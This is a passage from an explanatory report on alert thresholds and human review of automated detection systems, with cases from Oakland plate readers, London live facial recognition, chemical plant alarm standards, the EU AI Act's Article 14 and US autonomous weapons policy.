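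Queues also change where the review band should lie. When reviewers are busy, each extra item delays all those behind it, so its cost is higher than the minute it takes to review. If that cost rises from 1 to 5 in the earlier example, the imperfect reviewer's band narrows from 0.0066–0.25 to 0.015–0.19. If the law forbids action without review, the upper edge cannot move, and the deployer can shorten the queue only by hiring more reviewers or dismissing more items at the bottom of the band. The law protects people from wrongful stops, but dismissing more items produces more misses.

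Social media companies have studied this problem because they review huge numbers of posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual method of setting fixed score thresholds for removing a post and for sending it to a person. The paper's alternative takes account of congestion, weighing the harm from posts that nobody reviews against the harm from delay, and also counts what the classifier can learn from each human decision. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to test thresholds across markets and review queues before choosing them. The rules tested were based on how many people had seen a post as well as its score, which makes sense because a miss does more harm when more people see it.

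### Oakland's plate readers

Police in Oakland, California, had far more alerts than they could answer. Their 290 Flock Safety cameras photograph passing cars, and software compares the plates with "hot lists" of wanted vehicles. According to the police department's annual report, published with the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the cameras made 638,747,333 plate reads in 2025 and produced 1,099,837 alerts. Only about one read in 580 led to an alert, but that still averaged 126 alerts an hour. If each alert took a minute to look at, three reviewers would have to be on duty at all times for this alone.

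The department kept live alerts for stolen plates and stolen vehicles switched off because it did not have the staff to respond to so many. Stolen plates accounted for 620,331 alerts and stolen vehicles for 33,235, together 59% of the total. Police wanted to receive these alerts only in quieter hours, but Flock's software could not do this.

The cost rule can justify such a choice. An officer who goes looking for a stolen plate is not available for an emergency call, so responding may do more harm than good even when the alert is correct. Switching the alerts off at all hours is harder to justify, since officers are much less likely to be needed elsewhere on a quiet night.

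Some of the alerts were probably repeats. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* reports critic Bryan Culbertson's argument that only about 3,000 vehicles had been stolen in the period, so the same ones must have triggered alerts repeatedly. Stolen plates are a separate category, and cars stolen elsewhere also pass through Oakland, so this figure does not give an exact number of alerts per car. Still, grouping repeated sightings into one case would reduce the load without changing any threshold.

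The department logged 162 arrests and 51 recovered guns with help from the cameras in 2025. These figures are not enough to calculate a precision rate, because officers also search stored plate reads after a crime and the report does not include the number of wrong alerts. Some of the report's figures also conflict, such as the number of recovered vehicles, which is 174 in the text and 25 in a table.

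### Ranking in place of a threshold

Public health reviewers have faced a similar excess of alerts. The Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University checks up to 5 million data points a day, such as case counts and hospital admissions, for outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a conventional system, which flagged values far from their recent average, produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Reviewers abandoned it and went back to checking charts by hand, guided partly by the news. They then missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

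There were too many alerts, and they all looked equally urgent. If the first few were uninteresting, reviewers could not tell whether little had happened that day or the thresholds were wrong. Engineers would also have had to keep retuning the thresholds across millions of data streams as the data changed.

The new system ranks data points instead of applying an alert threshold. It scores each point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect under their own criteria. Reviewers start with the highest scores and stop when the items no longer seem worth their time. In a three-month trial, they recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before, and recorded events 54 times as fast.

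The 54-fold gain is relative to inspecting charts by hand, not to the abandoned alerts. The full system was only five or six times as fast as a ranked list alone, so much of the gain came from the ranking, before the team added filters, maps and other tools. The trial also had few reviewers, and it could not measure recall because it had no independent list of real events.

A ranked list makes the best use of limited time when items can wait for a daily review. It would not suit a gun detector in a school, where someone has to respond within seconds. How far down the list a reviewer gets also depends on their patience. The fiftieth item on a bad day may matter more than the first on a quiet day, so an operator who uses ranking still needs a fixed level of seriousness above which a person must always review the item.

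### Alarm limits in chemical plants

Refineries and chemical plants have had formal rules for alarms for decades. The main documents are the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. They are still in use. The current edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers alarm logs and performance measures, and Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) announced a fourth edition of EEMUA 191.

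IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their target figures for one operator's console:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average load in steady operation | about 1 alarm per 10 minutes |
| Peak load | no more than 10 alarms in any 10 minutes |
| Time in "flood", when alarms exceed what the operator can manage | under 1% |
| Mix of priorities | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

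One alarm in ten minutes is a tenth of what the reviewer in the queueing example can clear. A plant operator needs more time because they have to judge the alarm, find and correct its cause, and watch the process recover, which the guidance expects to take about ten minutes. A security guard who checks an image, telephones a school and waits for someone to answer has a job more like the plant operator's than that of a reviewer who clicks "confirm" or "dismiss". The targets are for large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them.

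The standards also call for a review of each alarm, known as rationalisation, in which a team decides whether the alarm should exist and records why. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* lists four things the team should establish: what has gone wrong, what the operator should do about it, how quickly, and what happens if nobody acts. A system should not raise an alarm that requires no response. Oakland's stolen-plate alerts would have failed this test from the start, because the department had no officers to send.

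The US Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of alarm rationalisation among the contributing factors in a gas well blowout that killed five workers in Oklahoma in January 2018, according to the safety consultancy exida.

Plant engineers also look for the few alarms that produce most of the alerts, often because a faulty sensor keeps switching them on and off. They fix these alarms individually, for instance by adding a short delay, before they consider changing the whole system. A camera that sends an alert whenever the same tree moves in the wind also needs its own fix. Raising the threshold for every camera would stop those alerts too, but the other cameras would then miss more people.

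### Can anyone price a wrongful stop?

Many people will object that some harms can't be expressed as a number. A wrongful stop at gunpoint can leave lasting fear and distrust, and it seems wrong to enter that in a formula as a cost of 20. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) raises a more practical objection, arguing that practitioners find error costs harder to interpret and choose than a limit on an error rate.

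The usual reply is that any threshold implies a price. If t is the threshold on a calibrated score, reversing the cost rule gives

C_FP ÷ C_FN = t ÷ (1 − t)

A police force that sets t at 0.90 treats a wrongful stop as nine times as bad as a missed suspect, even if nobody there has compared the two. At 0.50 it treats them as equally bad.

A limit on the false alarm rate still implies a weighting of misses against false alarms, and that weighting changes with the base rate. With the earlier likelihood cut-off of 200, a miss counts as 50 times as bad as a false alarm if one object in 10,000 is a real event, but only half as bad if one in 100 is. There is no obvious moral reason for this difference.

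The reply is correct, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It applies only to calibrated probabilities, so a face matcher's threshold of 0.64 implies no particular weighting of false alerts against missed ones until someone works out how often matches at that score are right. It also shows only that a threshold is consistent with some weighting, not that the weighting is fair or that the police may trade off the harm at all. Oakland's policy forbids officers to restrict anyone's freedom on the basis of a plate alert until they have checked by eye that the plate and the vehicle match the record. Recovering more stolen cars would not justify breaking this limit. The cost rule can still help the department decide which alerts officers should check.

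Officials who dislike assigning a value to harm can instead decide how many more people they would accept stopping wrongly to find one more wanted person. A probability threshold of t implies an answer of (1 − t) ÷ t, which is 49 at a threshold of 2% and one at 50%. This ratio applies to detections right at the threshold. The average alert is more likely to be correct, so overall precision can be good even when alerts near the threshold lead to far too many wrongful stops for each wanted person found.

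Officials do not have to agree on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If some think it is 20 times as bad and others say 100, the threshold should lie between 4.8% and 1.0%. The operator can then count how many past detections fell in that range. If there were only a handful, the disagreement hardly matters. If there were thousands, officials can look at a sample before they decide.

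## How London's police set and check a facial recognition threshold

London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The force ran every deployment between January and mid-October 2026 at a threshold of 0.64. National guidance tells forces to choose a threshold that detects as many wanted people as possible while keeping false alerts to an acceptable level, which is roughly how radar engineers choose theirs. A laboratory test has measured both missed matches and false alerts on a few hundred volunteers, while the force's own log covers millions of faces but can only show the false alerts.

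*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the force's policy, describes how the system handles each face. If a face matches nobody on the list, the system immediately deletes its biometric data and blurs it on the officers' screen. If the score reaches the threshold, the system alerts officers, who compare the two pictures before deciding what to do.

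### The 2022 laboratory test

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the National Physical Laboratory's test of NeoFace V4, the software from the Japanese company NEC that London's police were using. The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly from agencies for film extras, but also some police cadets. These recruits mixed with the crowd at five real deployments in the summer of 2022, four in London's West End and one in Cardiff. Each recruit walked past the cameras about ten times and had a barcode scanned after every pass, so the testers knew who had passed and when.

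The volunteers were not on the live watchlist. The laboratory saved the video and later replayed it against about 178,000 police custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It added the volunteers' own photographs to this set to measure recall, and left them out to measure false positives, so any match to a volunteer was wrong. Each measurement used about 4,000 passes.

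| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate, list of 178,000 | Expected rate, list of 10,000 | Asian, Black and White volunteers wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8, 22, 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4, 11, 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2, 4, 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | none seen | under 0.004% | 0, 0, 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 removed every false match in the test but increased the number of wanted people missed from 6 in 100 to 21 in 100.

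At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 22 of the 111 Black volunteers at least once, compared with 8 of the 98 Asian and 3 of the 170 White volunteers. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. At 0.58, 11 of the 15 people wrongly matched were Black and none were White. Mansfield judged the software equitable between ethnic groups at 0.60 and above, because the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

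That judgement is weaker than it sounds because only six people had a false match at 0.60, and a test with so few cases can detect only an extreme imbalance. Four of the six were Black and none were White, which fits the pattern at lower thresholds. The underlying gap in scores probably persists at 0.60, but it rarely leads to a false match at that threshold. A difference in recall narrowly missed statistical significance. With slightly looser face detection settings, the software recognised Black women on 83% of passes and everyone else on 90%, which gave a p-value of 0.051 against a cut-off of 0.05.

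Those looser settings raised overall recall at a match threshold of 0.60 from 85% to 89% and the number of false positives from 10 to 12, so the threshold isn't the only setting that affects accuracy. On the busiest day, the software recognised people taller than 170 cm on 91% of passes but shorter people on 77%, probably because others in the crowd blocked the camera's view of them. All five days were bright and sunny, so the test didn't measure accuracy in rain or on winter evenings.

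Mansfield's original report recommends a threshold of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update gives the laboratory's recommendation as 0.64, which is stricter. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 lowers recall by about six percentage points.

### A second product on the same volunteers

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused the 2022 video and photographs to test software from another company, Corsight. The Corsight software uses a different scoring scale from NeoFace. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, recall was 89% and the expected false alert rate with a watchlist of 18,000 was one in 5,700. At 63, there were no false alerts and recall was 83%, slightly higher than NeoFace's recall at 0.64.

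At a setting of 50, with a list of 18,000, the expected false alert rate was one in 1,900 for the volunteers overall but about one in 375 for Black women. There were no false alerts for White volunteers. The laboratory judged the software not equitable at this setting. A force that checked only the overall rate would have found no problem, because one in 1,900 is well within the national guidance of one in 1,000.

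With a list of 1,800, the laboratory judged the same threshold equitable because the expected rate for Black women fell to about one in 3,700, although the relative gap between the groups was unchanged. Under the laboratory's criteria, a significant difference counts only if it has practical consequences, so "equitable" describes a particular combination of software, threshold and watchlist. If a force bought the software because of this finding and then made its watchlist ten times longer, the finding would no longer apply.

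An average false alert rate also doesn't show how much the risk varies between people. The 21 false alerts at a threshold of 50 came from 10 people. In the 2022 test, one volunteer's photographs scored above 0.60 against five strangers, and Mansfield could not explain why. Someone with such a face could trigger false alerts repeatedly, even if the average passer-by almost never would.

### What the guidance asks for

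In *Key performance metrics* (2022), the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, sets out how forces in England and Wales should measure accuracy. Its two main measures are the true recognition rate (its name for recall) and the false alert rate, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who walk past the camera.

A force can measure the true recognition rate only by planting people whose movements it knows. The College warns forces and vendors against focusing too much on this rate, because lowering the threshold to raise it could produce more false alerts than officers can manage. It advises a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most situations, citing operational experience.

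Both figures go to the senior responsible officer, who decides how many false alerts are acceptable for the force's purpose. The guidance sets no threshold or minimum recall. In terms of the cost rule, the officer chooses how many missed suspects are worth one wrongful alert, but the guidance does not require them to record that ratio.

The College also says that crowd size greatly affects the number of false alerts and that watchlist size affects it less. But under the laboratory's scaling rule, doubling the watchlist doubles the number of false alerts, just as doubling the crowd does, as long as false alerts are rare. Up to the 2022 test, every London watchlist had fewer than 10,000 photographs. In 2026 the lists had between 14,874 and 18,800, so the same threshold should now produce roughly twice as many false alerts per face.

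### The 2026 record

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment with its watchlist size, threshold, alerts and outcomes. Adding up the rows from 6 January to 16 October gives:

| | |
|---|---|
| Deployments | 295 |
| Faces seen (the force's estimate) | about 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,878 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 17 |
| Arrests | 1,496 |

On these figures, precision was 99.4%. The log doesn't classify 13 of the alerts as true or false, and it lists about 50 more as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of these alerts were false, precision would be about 97%. A few rows do not add up, and the false alert rate for Uxbridge on 1 October is too low by a factor of 100, but none of this changes the overall result much.

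A correct match does not always lead to action. Slightly more than half the alerts ended in an arrest, and about 1,050 ended with no action.

The deployment with the highest false alert rate was in Cricklewood on 3 August, with one false alert from 3,500 faces, or 0.03%, less than a third of the College's limit. That limit is very loose for a force that scans so many faces. At a false alert rate of 0.1%, the force would still have met the guidance, but the year's 4.65 million faces would have produced about 4,650 false alerts, and only about 38% of all alerts would have been correct.

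Police records from street use are much better evidence on false alerts at a threshold of 0.64 than the laboratory test. The police recorded one false alert in about 273,000 faces. The test produced no false positives in 4,000 passes, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 13,000 for a watchlist of 18,000. The uncertainty is greater than that because the passes came from only about 400 people.

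### The same errors per face and per alert

The force reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. The British Transport Police, who police the railways, ran a pilot that scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false.

| | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
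| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | about 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | about 1 in 273,000 | 0.6% |
| British Transport Police pilot | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The railway pilot was as accurate per face as the London deployments, but its only alert was false. One false alert is too few to reliably estimate the error rate per face or per alert.

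The big difference is that the railway pilot produced far fewer correct alerts per face scanned. London's police had about one for every 1,600 faces in 2026, and at that rate the pilot would have produced around 200. The pilot may have used a much shorter watchlist, few people on the list may have passed the cameras, or the software may have missed them. The number of alerts alone is not enough to determine which.

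The frequency of alerts varies widely within London. Cameras near Tottenham Court Road station on 23 April scanned 55,970 faces and produced 14 alerts, about one for every 4,000 faces. In Deptford on 27 July they scanned 2,871 faces and produced seven alerts, about one for every 410. The force plans to mount cameras on street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, after a six-month pilot in Croydon that led to 173 arrests among more than 470,000 passers-by, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). If alerts in the West End remain as rare as they were near Tottenham Court Road, precision there will be slightly lower than elsewhere with the same software and threshold, because a smaller share of passers-by are wanted.

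### What the record leaves out

The log records only alerts, not the people the system missed, so it cannot be used to calculate recall. If recall on the street matched the laboratory's 79%, the roughly 2,860 alerts not recorded as false would imply about 760 occasions when the software failed to recognise a passer-by it should have recognised.

The true number of people missed may well be higher. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were sharp and taken on the same day as the video, whereas a custody photograph can be years old. The testers also asked volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera, but a person avoiding the police has good reason to look down. However, the laboratory replayed compressed video, which may have lowered its recall. Precision doesn't count missed people, so a figure of 99.4% is compatible with almost any of these possibilities.

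The log doesn't include anyone's ethnicity either. In the year to September 2025, eight of the 10 false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was too small to draw conclusions from.

Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a gap, but enough to raise a suspicion. Even if 40% of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, about three times their share of London's population, and every face was equally likely to trigger a false alert, eight or more of 10 false alerts would involve Black people only about 1% of the time.

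This calculation does not show that the software is at fault. False matches tend to link people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Black faces will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the software is equally good with every group. The calculation also treats the 10 alerts as independent, and they may not be if one person triggered several. The force could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and of the people behind each false alert. Readers of the log cannot tell whether the pattern continued in the 17 false alerts of 2026.

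### The critics and the force

Many of the critics' objections do not depend on error rates. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, called the technology "suspicionless mass surveillance" in its response to the laboratory's first test. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party politician in London, has also objected to surveilling everyone, whether or not the police suspect them of anything. In 2026 more than 99.9% of the faces scanned produced no alert, and a perfectly accurate system would still have scanned nearly all of those people.

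The police answer that the scan is brief, that the system deletes unmatched data at once, and that it finds people they need to find. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that the force's head, Commissioner Mark Rowley, argued that policing will fail unless it can "keep pace with criminals through technology". The 1,496 arrests are evidence for the police's case, but the log doesn't record how many of those people officers would have found without the system.

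*Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), Science & Technology in Policing's official summary of the laboratory report, stresses that at some settings the groups' results do not differ significantly. Big Brother Watch reads the same report as confirming significant race and sex bias, which the police are then trusted to avoid by choosing the right settings. Both descriptions are fair. The force has kept to 0.64 throughout 2026, which avoids the thresholds where the test found the clearest imbalance, but this is its own choice, and the College's guidance would allow a lower threshold.

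The group also wants the force to stop until Parliament legislates. Critics accuse the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). LBC reported that the force told the High Court its policy was lawful.

### The High Court's ruling

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when the software matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. Holgate and Farbey record that officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

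Tests on strangers largely miss errors caused by family resemblance. The 2022 volunteers included identical twins, whose photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other in searches of still images, well above 0.64. Fraternal twins scored no higher than strangers, so family resemblance does not always cause false matches, but no threshold in the range the police use would reliably separate very similar relatives.

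Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the force to court. After the force revised its policy in September 2024, they dropped their challenge to the old one on terms that included a payment to Thompson. They then challenged the new policy, arguing that it left officers too free to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in *Bridges* in 2020 because that force had no clear criteria for either decision.

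On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the new challenge. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the London policy allows live facial recognition only in three situations:

- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect major events and critical infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present

The judges found that these limits, together with the rules on watchlists and on approval by senior officers, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In the 2026 log, 280 of the 295 deployments were at crime hotspots and the other 15 were at events, including eight in the streets around Notting Hill on its carnival weekend.

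The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology and refused to admit expert reports on its geographical reach and effectiveness. The court therefore did not decide whether 17 false alerts are acceptable given 1,496 arrests, or whether it matters who is wrongly flagged. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also argues that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

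### Legislation

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, announced a new law, new safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee how police use this and future technologies. The government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the existing oversight official, supported the plan but asked for more detail on how the oversight would work. Until a new law takes effect, each police force's senior responsible officer decides how many false alerts are acceptable.

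## Which actions need a person's approval

When London's facial recognition system finds a match, an officer compares two pictures before acting. A designer could instead have the match automatically lock a gate or send a patrol car to make an arrest. The threshold determines how often false positives occur, but the harm each one does depends on the action that follows.

### Six actions in order of severity

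| Action | Harm if the alert is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | A false record of a person or car | Yes, if someone finds the record | Review afterwards |
| Point a camera | Brief extra attention, and a lost view of somewhere else | Yes, in seconds | Review afterwards |
| Notify a guard | Wasted minutes, perhaps an awkward question | Mostly | Review afterwards, with limits on what the guard may do |
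| Dispatch police | Officers arrive expecting a threat | Only until they arrive | Approval first |
| Detain someone | Lost liberty, fear, possible injury | Release ends it but doesn't erase it | Approval by an officer who has checked the evidence |
| Fire a weapon | Death | No | Approval first, or a veto where there is no time |

One action can lead to another. A log entry is nearly harmless until someone copies it to a list of wanted cars. Notifying a guard is a mild step if the guard goes to look, but not if the guard is armed and the message is "gunman". A deployer should therefore judge an action by what usually follows it, especially if the people who act later tend not to check again.

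Whether an action needs a person's approval depends mostly on how much harm it could do and whether it can be reversed. The time available also matters, because approval is useless if it comes after the event. A guard can take a minute to decide how to respond to a trespasser, but a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile.

The fourth factor is whether the person can detect something the machine can't. An officer in Oakland who checks a plate alert by eye can notice that the camera read an 8 as a B, or that the wanted vehicle is a van and this one is a saloon. A border agent who receives only the still picture the classifier has already examined can add less, although people are still better than software at recognising a cow in an odd position. If the reviewer has no extra evidence and no better judgement, requiring approval adds delay but prevents few errors.

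### Approval, veto and review afterwards

A system that requires approval waits until a person agrees, while a system subject to a veto goes ahead unless a person stops it in time. Military writers call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". In practice, they differ when the person does nothing, whether because they are busy, confused or out of the room: the first system doesn't act, and the second does.

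Suppose a system sends 100 alerts, and an operator has time to examine 80 and judges them all correctly. The other 20 contain the same mix of true and false alerts as the 80 examined.

| | Operator must approve | Operator can veto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 alerts are real | 2 real events get no response | 18 wrongful actions |
| 90 of the 100 alerts are real | 18 real events get no response | 2 wrongful actions |

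A veto is therefore a poor safeguard for a system with low precision, as most systems that look for rare events are. It also works only if the operator has time to notice the alert, understand it and press the button. If that takes 15 seconds and the system acts after 10, the operator can't stop it.

Reviewing an automated action afterwards cannot protect the first person affected by an error, though it can protect others later if the system records what it detected and someone has the authority to change the system. Such review is enough when the system turns a camera, but far from enough for an arrest, which a person should approve beforehand.

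A person can also approve a class of actions in advance. A commander might authorise a ship to fire at anything that approaches from a given direction above a given speed. The commander has then judged a rule, not any particular target, and the quality of that judgement depends on whether the situation still resembles the one the commander had in mind.

### What a deployment boundary should contain

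A deployer should write these decisions down before switching the system on. The following invented example is for a camera system that watches a railway freight yard at night:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Places | Inside the fence only, with the public footpath masked out of the picture |
| Conditions | Visibility above 50 metres; below that, the system warns the guard that it may miss people |
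| Object classes | People and vehicles, but not faces or weapons |
| Permitted actions | The system may log, turn the camera and notify the guard; only a person may call the police |
| Absent reviewers | After 60 seconds without an answer, the alert goes to the duty manager; after three minutes, a loudspeaker plays a warning |
| Changes | New software, new cameras or a new object class need fresh approval from the system owner |

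The rule for absent reviewers should never let the system take a more severe action because nobody answered. In the freight yard, an unanswered alert leads to a recorded warning, which does little harm if the intruder is a fox. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, so a hospital alert about a failing patient needs a second and a third person to receive it if the first doesn't answer, and the boundary should name them.

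Each approval should also have a time limit. Otherwise, if an operator approves an action against a particular vehicle and then loses sight of it, the system could act on the next similar vehicle it finds.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts some of this into law for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the basic duty to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to ignore, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (text published by activeMind.legal). The overseer must also be aware of the danger of relying too heavily on the system. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so the power to veto outputs can satisfy these general duties.

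The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is because of the significant consequences of an incorrect match, according to Recital 73, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles. The recital, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from different organisations, and one of them can be the system's operator.

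The benefit of having two people confirm a match separately depends heavily on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But if half of each reviewer's mistakes involve lookalikes that would fool anyone, both will still confirm about 5%. Requiring two confirmations also means missing more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, again independently, at least one of them will reject 19%.

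*Article 14* exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so a police force can't exempt itself. The exception removes only the second check, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. Article 5 of the Act separately forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is based solely on the output of a real-time police system.

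Still, the result is odd, because a supermarket looking for known shoplifters would need two people to confirm a match, while a border force, which can detain and deport people, might need only one. Governments can reasonably argue that an officer in a moving crowd has no time to find a colleague, but that argument is much weaker for an asylum case that takes months.

The Article 5 ban has applied since February 2025, but Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for these systems on 2 August 2026, but was postponed by the Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act. The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification.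 The Act doesn't apply in Britain or to military systems.

### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgment

The main US rules on military systems that can fire are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The current debate concerns the second edition (2023). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

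The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person watches and can stop.

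The 2023 text of the policy doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people, including officers, believe that the policy does. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said publicly that it did, and *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this "simply wrong". The belief has lasted, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported a Pentagon official's assurance in 2026 that a human is always in the loop. That assurance may well describe current practice.

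Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. They need another approval if changes to the software, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures go beyond what the earlier review covered. Civilian deployers could copy that list almost word for word into the "changes" row of their own boundary.

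The directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator.

Some weapons don't need the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. This exemption covers only "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people. However, the system relies on its own classification to apply that limit. If the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, nothing shows that the target is outside the permitted class.

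"Appropriate" has no definition. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the second edition for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the first. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the American government defended the vagueness in a 2016 statement to the United Nations, arguing that the right level of judgment changes with the setting. The right level does change, and a single rule for a drone strike and a missile defence battery would probably be bad. But someone needs to write down what the standard means in each setting, or nobody can tell when an operator has broken it.

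Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who is responsible if they hit something else.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter that the "compressed" schedule could endanger American troops and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

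The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more concrete. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes, its draft defence bill of 10 June would require:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to do it
- a way to intervene or end an engagement, and a fail-safe that restores manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
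- a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The draft would also forbid using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. At the time, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass it, and the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

### When there are only seconds to decide

Militaries want the exemption for defensive weapons because crews may have only seconds to decide. Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears over the horizon 25 km from a ship, and the crew want to destroy it at least 8 km away. The missile reaches that point in 57 seconds. An interceptor averaging 800 metres a second needs 10 seconds to get there, so the radar and the crew have about 47 seconds to confirm the track and decide, or about 9 seconds if the missile is three times as fast.

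Approving each shot is even harder when several missiles arrive together. If six of the slower missiles do so and one person takes 10 seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes after 60 seconds, which is too late. A person can still approve the defence as a whole or veto a shot, but can't examine every target.

The Patriot, a US Army air defence system, was built for such attacks. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another battery hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

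According to the findings of a British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry, published in May 2004, the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the stored criteria. Those criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

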